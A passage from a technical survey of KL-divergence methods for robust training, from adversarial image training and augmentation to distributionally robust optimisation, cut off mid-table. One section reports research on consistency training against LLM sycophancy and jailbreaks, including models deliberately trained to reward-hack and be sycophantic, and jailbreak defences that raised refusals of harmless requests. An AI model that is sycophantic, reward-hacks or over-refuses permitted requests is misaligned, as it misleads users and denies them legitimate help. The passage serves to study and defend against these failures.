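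Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. At β = 6 it was rare, though one run in ten was unstable on CIFAR-100 at a batch size of 128. This objection therefore does not undermine the main results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 at β = 6, particularly where researchers used AutoAttack, but it does apply to comparisons at low β on data with many classes. It may also apply to the SVHN network in the overfitting table, since its best checkpoint had 59.50% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 40.36% under AutoAttack.

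Some unstable runs recovered on their own, apparently after a difficult batch caused a large update. The researchers imitated this by adding random noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever their convergence measure passed a threshold. This raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs, whereas adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) did not solve the problem.

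### The cost of the search

Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a training update with a ten-step search at nine times that of an ordinary update, and a rough count gives the same ratio. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, sending gradients back through the layers takes about one more and computing gradients for the weights takes about another, so an ordinary update takes about three. TRADES needs one unit for the clean prediction, two for each of the ten search steps (which don't need weight gradients), and six to update the network on both versions of the image, for a total of 27. Software that computes the weight gradients during the search and then discards them will be slower.

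Friendly adversarial training skips some of these steps by ending the search soon after the network misclassifies the perturbed image. Images that the network classifies with low confidence then need only a step or two, and the network doesn't have to train on extreme perturbations before it can handle mild ones. The method doesn't seem to reduce robustness. Croce and colleagues list a WRN-34-10 trained this way at 84.52% clean and 53.51% robust accuracy, close to the TRADES figures for the same architecture. The method skips fewer steps as training succeeds, because the search must run to the end on every image the network still classifies correctly.

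One-step methods save much more computation. By the same count, an update takes two units for the search and three for the weights, less than a fifth of the TRADES total. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step method, N-FGSM, with ten-step training on CIFAR-100. At a radius of 8/255, N-FGSM reached 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack and ten-step training reached 23.78%. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to zero and ten-step training to 4.13%.

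That fall to zero is called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. *SORA* connects the collapse to the fixed size of the training perturbation. After the collapse, one network with a training radius of 8/255 withstood one-step changes of 6/255 but failed under changes of 2/255 in the same direction. It had learned to handle the distances used in training but not the ones in between.

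SORA therefore adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the starting image, p the sign of each entry of g, and H the matrix of second derivatives. If the image moves by a step α in the direction p, the loss changes by approximately

α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. If the surface curves downwards along p, so that pᵀHp is negative, this is largest at α = ‖g‖₁ / (−pᵀHp). If it doesn't curve downwards, SORA takes the largest step it allows. The method never computes H. It estimates the curvature by comparing the gradient at the start of the step with the gradient at the end, which the network update produces anyway, and applies the result to the next batch. It then draws a separate step for each pixel value, at random between zero and α, so that the network can't adapt to a single distance.

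SORA trains with cross-entropy, and its experiments use TRADES only as a reference that takes more compute. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and another one-step method both fell below 2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the differences in robust accuracy were only 1.4 to 3.0 points, but SORA was 8 to 9 points more accurate on clean images. Removing the adaptive step size on PathMNIST lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

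## Random and meaning-preserving changes, in images and text

A method can avoid the computation of a worst-case search by changing inputs at random, or in ways that keep their meaning, and still penalise the divergence between predictions. However, the TRADES comparison showed that stability under random noise gives almost no protection against an attacker.

### AugMix: three views of one image

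AugMix protects against corruptions such as blur, snow and camera noise, which lower accuracy without any attacker. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built each altered image in three steps:

1. Put the image through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating or shifting it.
2. Average the three results, using random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original image, again with a random weight.

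A long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition, and the blending keeps the result close to the original. Running the procedure twice gives two altered views. If the classifier returns p for the original and q₁ and q₂ for the views, their average is M = (p + q₁ + q₂)/3, and the loss is

CE(p, y) + λ · ⅓ [ KL(p‖M) + KL(q₁‖M) + KL(q₂‖M) ]

The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, extended from two distributions to three. In the running example, suppose the original prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and the two views' predictions are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.25). The average of the three is (0.75, 0.25). The KL divergences of the predictions from this average are 0.072, 0.054 and 0, and the penalty is their mean, 0.042. With only the first two predictions, the penalty would be 0.063.

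The penalty stays bounded for the same reason as with two distributions, but the limit on each KL term is log 3, or 1.099, because M gives each prediction a weight of one third. Suppose the model confidently classifies both views as dogs, with predictions of (0.001, 0.999). KL(p‖q) is then 5.89, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.50. Random operations will badly distort a few views, and the bound stops these from dominating the average loss.

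Hendrycks and colleagues tested the result on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the usual test sets. They removed any training operation that resembled one of the test corruptions. The table gives error rates for a small wide residual network.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
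| One random chain, with the divergence penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with the divergence penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the altered images. On CIFAR-10-C, they account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points and the penalty for 1.9, while on CIFAR-100-C the penalty adds 3.9 points. The penalty also changes how the network learns from the altered images. In AugMix, the label loss uses only the original image, so the altered images affect training only through the divergence. Without the penalty, they can affect training only through their labels. The last two rows therefore compare training the network to make similar predictions across views of an image with training it to predict the label from each view.

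Unlike TRADES, AugMix does not lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, it reduced the clean error of a ResNet-50 from 23.9% to 22.4%. But AugMix was tested on corruptions, not attacks, so the results are no evidence of worst-case robustness. Adversarial training on the same small network gave an error of 26.2% on CIFAR-10-C, barely better than ordinary training, so resistance to small worst-case changes gives little protection against everyday corruptions.

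### Matching two images after attacking both

Comparing random views of an image can still help against attackers if the method attacks each view first. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) took two random augmentations of each training image, ran PGD on both, and penalised the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions on the two attacked images. They added this penalty to the usual adversarial loss, so the method still needs the slow PGD search and runs it twice per image.

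They also tried the same penalty on views they had not attacked. All three networks in the table used ordinary adversarial training and the same varied augmentations on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| Between unattacked views | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| Between attacked views | 86.45% | 56.38% |

Matching unattacked views raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Attacking only one of the two views gave almost the same robust accuracy, 53.20%. Tack and colleagues think attacking both views helps because attacked predictions carry information about which classes an image resembles, and the penalty makes that information agree across views. In 77% of successful attacks, the network switched to the wrong class it had ranked highest on the clean image.

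Adversarially trained networks tend to have low confidence, so Tack and colleagues doubled the logits before computing the divergence. In the running example, this raises the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.063 to 0.098.

At the end of training, the full method had 48.57% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.43% for adversarial training with simple crops and flips. Little of that gap comes from the penalty, which added 1.2 points under PGD, while the more varied augmentations added 10.3. Much of the gain also comes from preventing robust overfitting, since the best checkpoints differ by only 1.4 points under AutoAttack. With TRADES, the new method slightly lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, from 49.32% to 49.01%.

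### Noise that leads to a certificate

In randomised smoothing, stability under random noise protects against worst-case changes. The certified radius grows with the share of noisy copies of an input that receive the same label.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, trained for this directly. They add Gaussian noise to an image several times, average the predictions to get M, and penalise the cross-entropy of each noisy prediction qᵢ with M as the target:

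average of H(M, qᵢ) = H(M) + average of KL(M‖qᵢ)

Here M is the first argument of the KL divergence, whereas in AugMix it is the second. The penalty is therefore unbounded, because a noisy prediction can assign almost no probability to a label that is likely under M.

The entropy term H(M) discourages uniform predictions, which are consistent but useless. If two noisy copies get the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the average KL divergence is 0.071 and the entropy of M is 0.562, for a total cross-entropy of 0.633. A classifier that returned (0.5, 0.5) for both would do better on KL divergence alone, which would be zero, but worse on cross-entropy, which would be 0.693. In their MNIST experiments, Jeong and Shin found that KL divergence or squared error alone also improved certified robustness, but by less, and that giving either a large weight often drove the predictions close to uniform.

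The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. SmoothAdv trains the smoothed classifier against PGD attacks, and its row shows the best version from an extensive search over settings. The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero.

| Training | Certified at radius 0 | Certified at radius 1 | Average radius | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
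| Noisy images only | 65.7% | 22.0% | 0.525 | 4.6 |
| With the penalty, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 36.4% | 0.725 | – |
| With the penalty, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 37.8% | 0.737 | 8.7 |
| SmoothAdv | 53.1% | 37.2% | 0.717 | 23.1 |

With λ = 10, the penalty raises certified accuracy by 14 points at radius 1 and lowers it by less than one point at radius 0. It also performs as well as the search-based method and takes about a third of the time. A similar penalty that keeps each noisy prediction close to the clean one did not help, and its average radius was 0.521. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the added requirement of good predictions on clean images, which the vote never uses.

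The guarantee is computed by counting votes after training, so a low penalty does not by itself provide one. Giving the penalty a large weight can also make the guarantee worthless. With the weight λ set to 40 on MNIST, classifiers often received the largest possible radius on every input while their accuracy fell to chance.

### Changing text: embeddings and dropout

Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". PGD therefore can't take small steps in text. One workaround is to follow gradients, as with pixels, to make small changes to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. The result usually matches no real word, so an attacker couldn't type it. The other workaround is to change the wording itself, by paraphrasing or adding text. This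 produces realistic inputs, but no simple radius limits the changes, and someone has to check that the right answer stays the same.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) perturbs the embeddings while fine-tuning language models, that is, adapting models trained on general text to a task with fewer examples. Its penalty is the largest value of KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) within a small box around the embeddings. The search starts from random noise and takes a single gradient step, as in virtual adversarial training (VAT). *SMART* also penalises the divergence between the model's current predictions and those of an average of its earlier versions, which keeps fine-tuning from changing the model too quickly.

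SMART raised the language model BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Without the search penalty, accuracy was 84.8%, so most of the gain comes from that penalty. On RTE, a similar task with only 2,500 training examples, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Accuracy was 70.8% without the search penalty and 71.2% without the other penalty, so either one alone was enough for nearly all of the improvement.

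Jiang and colleagues tested the robustness of SMART on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to mislead language models. With a larger model, RoBERTa, SMART raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. This result does not measure worst-case robustness, because the questions, though hard, are fixed and were not chosen to defeat the SMART model. The search radius was also only 0.00001 per coordinate, far less than the change from one word to another.

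R-Drop leaves the input alone and changes the network instead. Dropout is a common technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, passed each input through the network twice, with different units switched off, and added this penalty to the label loss on both predictions:

(α/2) [ KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁) ]

For the two predictions in the running example, this is 0.269α. Dropout trains many partial networks, but users run the full one. R-Drop is meant to reduce that mismatch. For a linear model, Liang and colleagues prove that if the average divergence between partial networks is at most ε, the gap between their average loss and the full network's loss is at most a constant times √ε.

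On eight translation tasks, R-Drop raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 32.44 to 34.68. On the GLUE language-understanding tests, it raised BERT's average score from 82.85 to 84.06. These gains are on ordinary inputs. Because R-Drop never changes the input, its penalty gives no direct protection against altered text, whether the changes are random or chosen by an attacker.

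### When sampled answers minimise KL divergence

A large language model can give a good answer to a plain prompt and a bad one when the prompt contains a misleading cue. In sycophancy, the model adopts a user's wrong opinion. In a jailbreak, a role-play or other framing leads the model to answer a harmful request that it would refuse if asked directly. Consistency training teaches the model to answer the altered prompt as it answers the plain one.

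Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). BCT samples an answer y from the original model π₀ given the plain prompt x, then trains the model π to produce y when given the altered prompt x′. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, with no KL term, but its average over sampled answers is

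average of −log π(y|x′) = H( π₀(·|x) ) + KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x′) )

The original model stays frozen, so its entropy is constant and minimising the loss minimises the KL divergence. Suppose the model answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, but A 60% and B 40% after a user suggests B. These are the predictions from the running example, so training can reduce the divergence by at most 0.226.

This holds only if the answers are random samples from the model's full distribution. If an engineer always takes the most probable answer, the target becomes (1, 0), and training pushes the model towards giving A a probability of 1. If a filter removes some answers, the model learns the distribution of the remaining ones. With only one sample per prompt, the equation is still correct on average, but the model may memorise that answer.

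For answers with many tokens, the divergence between whole answers equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over partial answers drawn from the first distribution. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) notes that this equality does not hold when the partial answers come from another source. When there are few possible outputs, a method can compute the divergence without sampling whole answers. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) does this for models that use software tools, by comparing the probabilities of choosing each tool before and after the tools are renamed.

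The frozen target also prevents the model from collapsing to a single answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that minimised only the symmetrised KL divergence between a model's answers to paraphrased questions. The model learned to give the same answer to every question. Doing so in BCT would raise the loss, because the target is the original model's answers, which differ between questions.

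### What consistency training achieves in language models

BCT works well when the original answers are good. Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied it to five models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). After training, Gemma 3 4B resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 74.0% of questions, up from 62.1%, with no loss of accuracy on unmodified questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2%.

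For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken one. They compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the network's internal activations using a squared distance. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

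| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, much as TRADES lowers clean accuracy to gain stability. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the matching to other internal quantities. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for attention weights, which form a probability distribution because they sum to 1.

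The jailbreaks in these tests came from a fixed collection. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, also tested against an attacker that adapts. Their method, OPCT, reverses the order of the KL divergence. The model in training answers the altered prompt, and the frozen original, given the plain prompt, scores each token of that answer. The average difference in log-probability, summed over the tokens, is

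KL( π(·|x′) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

In the multiple-choice example, this divergence is 0.311. An answer of B contributes log(0.4/0.1) = 1.386, so training makes B less likely. The answers used in BCT all come from the plain prompt, whereas OPCT corrects the mistakes the model currently makes on the altered prompt.

Averaged over three models, sycophancy fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with OPCT. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and OPCT withstood about 99% of the attacks. Their figures for BCT conflict, so the size of OPCT's advantage is unclear. The abstract gives a defence rate of 87%, but the introduction gives 87% as the share of harmful behaviours that the attacker elicited. An adaptive attacker is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks, but like PGD it can miss attacks that would succeed,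 so the 99% figure is not a guarantee.

Consistency may also fail to carry over to new wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) tested a method that penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between answers to differently worded prompts. On Llama models, it gave the lowest divergence of the methods compared when the wordings were like those in training, but it lost that advantage on unseen wordings and tasks. By contrast, Chua and colleagues found that using BCT to train on one kind of misleading cue also reduced the effect of eight others. However, BCT needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and some cues, such as the order of answers in a multiple-choice question, cannot be removed.

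Consistency training can make a model worse if its answers to unaltered prompts are already bad, just as TRADES can stabilise a wrong prediction. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained models to misbehave and then applied BCT and ACT. Reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell by 48.5 points with BCT and 55.2 with ACT. But sycophancy rose by an average of 10.0 points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT. It fell in 7 of 20 BCT runs, a split that chance could produce, but in only 2 of 20 ACT runs.

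Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. They recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

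## KL divergence between distributions of training data

The methods described so far mostly use KL divergence to compare two predictions. Other robust training methods use it to compare the distribution of the training data with one that the classifier might be used on later. For example, a hospital's records may contain many patients who had one combination of tests and few who had another. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that these proportions reflect which tests doctors ordered, and may change as medical practice does. A classifier with a low average loss on the old mix of patients can do badly on a new one.

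### The worst mix within a KL limit

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order if they know only the mean and variance of demand.

In the KL version, P is the distribution of the training examples, Q is another distribution over labelled examples, and ρ is the largest shift to guard against:

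min over θ of max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

In ordinary adversarial training, the inner maximisation alters each image. Here it leaves the images alone and changes how common each one is.

The inner problem has one unknown for every training example, but it reduces to a search over a single positive number, λ (unrelated to the λ in TRADES). Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, and for any λ define

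Q_λ(i) = P(i) exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any other distribution Q, writing out KL(Q‖Q_λ) and rearranging gives

E_Q[ℓ] = λ log Z + λ KL(Q‖P) − λ KL(Q‖Q_λ)

The last divergence cannot be negative, and KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ. So for every allowed Q and every λ,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ

The two sides are equal if Q = Q_λ and λ has the value that makes KL(Q_λ‖P) exactly ρ. The lowest value of the right-hand side is therefore the worst expected loss:

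max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ of { λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ }

The right-hand side is the dual of the inner problem. The same inequality holds with any bounded function in place of ℓ/λ, a result that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Donsker and Varadhan. The derivation also gives the worst distribution, which is found by multiplying each example's probability by exp(ℓ/λ) and rescaling.

Suppose four equally likely examples have losses 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the average loss is 0.5. At λ = 1 the multipliers are 1, 1, 1 and e² = 7.39. The hard example's weight rises from 0.25 to 7.39/10.39 = 0.71, which raises the expected loss to 1.42. The divergence from the original distribution is 0.47 nats. The dual gives the same expected loss, λ log Z + λρ = 0.954 + 0.468 = 1.422.

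| λ | Weight of the hard example | Expected loss | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 0.468 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.124 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.386 |

Once ρ reaches log 4, or 1.386, the worst distribution consists of the hard example alone, and a higher limit changes nothing.

Run in reverse, the same calculation finds the smallest shift that would make a result fail. In the example, a shift of 0.144 nats is enough to double the average loss. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) applies this to policy experiments by computing the smallest KL shift in the recipients' characteristics that would overturn a finding. In a health insurance experiment in Oregon, the effect on outpatient visits was the hardest to overturn.

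### Why reweighting misses small changes to an image

KL(Q‖P) is infinite when Q gives positive probability to an input that has zero probability under P. If P is the empirical distribution of the training data, every Q with finite divergence from P is therefore a reweighting of the existing training examples. The divergence would be infinite if an attacker raised one pixel of one training photograph by a single intensity level, but finite if the attacker replaced most of the cat photographs with copies of truck photographs already in the data.

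KL divergence does not depend on how similar two inputs are, which can be an advantage. Spini chose it partly because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible transformation of the data, such as replacing incomes with their logarithms. Similarly, rearranging the pixels of every image in two data sets in the same way leaves the divergence between them unchanged, even though the images become unrecognisable.

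Reversing the arguments allows new inputs. Under the constraint KL(P‖Q) ≤ ρ, Q must keep some probability on every training example, but it can put up to 1 − exp(−ρ) of its probability anywhere else, which is 37% at ρ = 0.468. The constraint still doesn't depend on how close the new inputs are to the training examples, so it treats a slightly altered image of a cat the same as random static.

Wasserstein distances can represent small changes to the data. Kuhn and colleagues describe two distributions as piles of sand, where the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Moving sand further takes more work, so the distributions within a small Wasserstein distance of a set of training photographs include those in which the photographs are slightly altered.

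With a suitable transport cost, this becomes ordinary adversarial training. The cost is zero for moving a photograph within its ℓ∞ ball and infinite for moving it further or changing its label. The worst distribution then moves each photograph to the point in its ball with the highest loss. This cost is not a true distance, so the set of allowed distributions strictly belongs to the wider family of optimal-transport sets. A Wasserstein limit usually applies to the average movement instead, so an attacker can move a few photographs a long way and leave the rest unchanged.

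### Outliers and wrong labels

Because the weights grow exponentially with the loss, mistakes in the data can dominate training. With cross-entropy and λ = 1, the multiplier exp(ℓ) is one divided by the probability the classifier assigns to the recorded label.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 training photographs have the wrong label, and a good classifier gives the true class of every photograph a probability of 0.99. Each correctly labelled photograph has a multiplier of 1/0.99. If the remaining 0.01 goes to the wrong label, each mislabelled photograph has a multiplier of 100. The multipliers add up to 1,000 for the 990 correctly labelled photographs and 1,000 for the 10 mislabelled ones, so 1% of the data gets half the total weight. The imbalance gets worse as the classifier becomes more confident in the true classes.

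### When the result is the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that distributionally robust training with KL divergence and other f-divergences can have no useful effect for classification.

The first theorem covers the case where every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0. The worst Q shifts weight from correct answers to mistakes, and it doesn't matter which mistakes gain weight because they all have the same loss. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error. At ρ = 0.5, a classifier with an ordinary error of 10% has a worst-case error of about 50%, and one with 20% has about 66%. A classifier with a lower ordinary error also has a lower worst-case error, until the worst-case error reaches 100%, so choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case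 error means choosing the one with the lowest ordinary error.

In practice, training uses a smoother loss such as cross-entropy. The second theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. The robust problem then always has a solution that predicts, for every input, the most probable label under the original distribution, as ordinary training does.

The third theorem covers binary classification with models of limited capacity, as real models are. For any solution that robust training reaches, there is a steeper loss with which ordinary training could reach the same solution. A steeper loss penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones. For example, the logistic loss is log[1 + exp(−m)], where m is the logit gap in favour of the recorded label. With this loss and λ fixed at 1, robust training minimises the average of 1 + exp(−m), which is the exponential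 loss plus a constant. For a confident mistake with m = −5, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148.

Robust training can still have an effect under the third theorem, because a steeper loss can lead a limited model to a different classifier. But the effect is only greater sensitivity to outliers, which does not generally protect against a change in the data.

### Reweighting groups

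Hu and colleagues attribute this problem to Q being free to reweight each example separately. They propose dividing the data into groups, such as classes or collection sites, and letting Q change only the proportions of the groups. The KL solution has the same form, with each group's weight multiplied by exp(L/λ), where L is the group's average loss.

If the hard example in the four-example case shares a group with one easy example, the group averages are 1 and 0, and at λ = 1 the first group gets a weight of 0.73. The hard example then has a weight of 0.37, about half of what it had when Q could weight each example separately. In a group of a thousand, one wrong label would have little effect.

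Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models and ρ = 0.5. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the error on the original mix of groups, and the second is the error on the worst mix within the KL limit.

| Data | Groups | Ordinary training | Reweighting examples | Reweighting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Classes | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
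| Letter | Classes | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
| MNIST | Classes | 10.0%, 14.4% | 11.5%, 15.9% | 12.7%, 13.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Subcategories | 19.0%, 35.6% | 20.6%, 37.8% | 23.3%, 31.1% |

Reweighting single examples gave a higher ordinary error than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, and a lower worst-mix error in only two. Reweighting groups lowered the worst-mix error in 11 of the 12, but raised the error on the original mix in most of them. The test favours the group method because it uses the same groups and limit as training, so choosing the wrong groups would reduce the gain.

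Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, drops the KL limit and allows any mixture of the groups. A weighted average of losses cannot exceed the largest loss, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss.

Group DRO can fail with large networks. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) explains that such a network can reach zero training error on every group, including the smallest, and still do badly on the worst group at test time. Once every training loss is near zero, reweighting the groups has little effect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how Sagawa and colleagues addressed this with strong weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, and early stopping. With these additions and correct group labels, Group DRO can raise worst-group accuracy well above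 that of ordinary training on biased image data.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) uses KL divergence again, as a penalty that pulls the group weights towards equality, because the weights otherwise tended to collapse onto one hard group on small data sets. One of its groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training scans, few enough for a network to memorise. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also has a parameter that limits how far the weights can move from equality.

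Groups can also change during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often a language model solves them, and updates the groups as the model improves. By step 300, more than 80% of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts were on groups that held less than 20% of the data.

### Tilted losses

Instead of limiting the shift to ρ, one can charge for it. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the loss

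(1/t) log[ (1/N) Σ exp(tℓᵢ) ]

where N is the number of examples and t is the tilt. With t = 1/λ, this is the first term of the dual. For positive t it equals the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] − (1/t) KL(Q‖P), where P gives all the examples equal weight, so each nat of shift costs 1/t. The tilted loss approaches the average loss as t approaches zero and the largest single loss as t grows. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes that its counterpart for a whole population is the entropic risk, a quantity from decision theory.

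The tilt can also be negative, which offers a way to handle outliers. At t = −1, the hard example in the set of four has a multiplier of exp(−2), which reduces its weight from 0.25 to 0.04. Training then optimises for a favourable distribution instead of an unfavourable one. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics have this optimistic form.

The user must decide whether the tilt t should be positive or negative, because the loss alone does not show whether an example is rare but genuine or mislabelled. For data with both noisy labels and unequal classes, Li and colleagues apply tilting at two levels, to examples and to groups. A negative tilt within each class would suppress the mislabelled examples, while a positive tilt between classes would protect the rare classes. In their experiments, training with tilting took at most two to three times as long as ordinary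 training. Their proofs about how the solution changes with t mostly assume simple models such as logistic regression.

### Pushing two distributions of inputs apart

The KL penalties in earlier sections make a divergence small. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from the idea of making one large. For a photograph x with label y, they define two distributions over images. The distance distribution d is Gaussian noise around x. The victim distribution v favours images on which the classifier has a high loss for the label y:

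v(x′) = exp( c·ℓ(x′) ) / Z

Here ℓ(x′) is the cross-entropy with the label y, c is a positive constant, and Z is the integral of exp(c·ℓ) over all possible images. Adversarial examples lie where d and v overlap, so pushing d and v apart should make such examples rarer.

The aim is probabilistic robustness, the chance that the classifier still gives the right label after a random change drawn from d. The paper's main theorem is

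probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − [ log Z − H(d) − KL(d‖v) ] / γ

where γ is the smallest value of c·ℓ on any misclassified image. The proof begins by writing out the divergence:

KL(d‖v) = −H(d) + log Z − c·E_d[ℓ]

The bracket in the bound is therefore c·E_d[ℓ], the scaled average loss under random noise. Every misclassified image contributes at least γ to that average, so the share of misclassified images is at most c·E_d[ℓ]/γ.

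When the classifier mislabels an image, it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2 and γ is at least c log 2. If the average loss under noise is 0.1, the classifier is right on at least 1 − 0.1/0.693, or about 86%, of the noisy copies.

Raising KL(d‖v) alone would not be enough. Because v must integrate to 1, the classifier could lower v near the photograph by raising its loss everywhere else. Suppose the space of images consists of ten equal cells, d lies entirely in the photograph's cell, and c = 1. If the loss is 0.5 in every cell, the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30. If the loss rises to 1 in the photograph's cell and to 3 in the other nine, the divergence increases to 4.21, even though the classifier has become worse at classifying inputs in the photograph's cell.

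The objective is therefore KL(d‖v) − log Z, which falls from −0.5 to −1 in this example. The divergence also contains a log Z term that cancels this one exactly, so the objective equals the average loss under noise. That loss does not depend on images far from the photograph, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the − log Z term as a penalty on vulnerability across the whole space of images.

Taken literally, the theory therefore leads to training on random noise, which gives almost no protection against an attacker. The practical algorithm instead draws adversarial images with 100 noisy gradient steps, then multiplies each image's loss ℓ by a weight proportional to exp(−βℓ). With many samples per photograph, setting β equal to c, the strength of the sampling's preference for high losses, would cancel that preference and leave plain noise training. Zhang and colleagues use c = 0.42 and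 β = 0.001, because in a batch of different photographs a large β would remove nearly all the weight from the hard photographs.

With large batches, the algorithm provably follows the gradient of a tilted loss over the noise around each photograph, with a tilt of c − β = 0.419. It also gives slightly less weight to vulnerable photographs. By the identity for tilted losses, it trains against the worst reweighting of random noise, with a penalty proportional to the reweighted distribution's KL divergence from the original. The lower bound on probabilistic robustness still holds for the tilted loss, but it is looser.

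The table compares ResNet-18 networks. "Noise" is the probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale tested, 0.2. It can exceed clean accuracy, so it is probably measured only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD, 20 steps | Noise | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD, 20 steps | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
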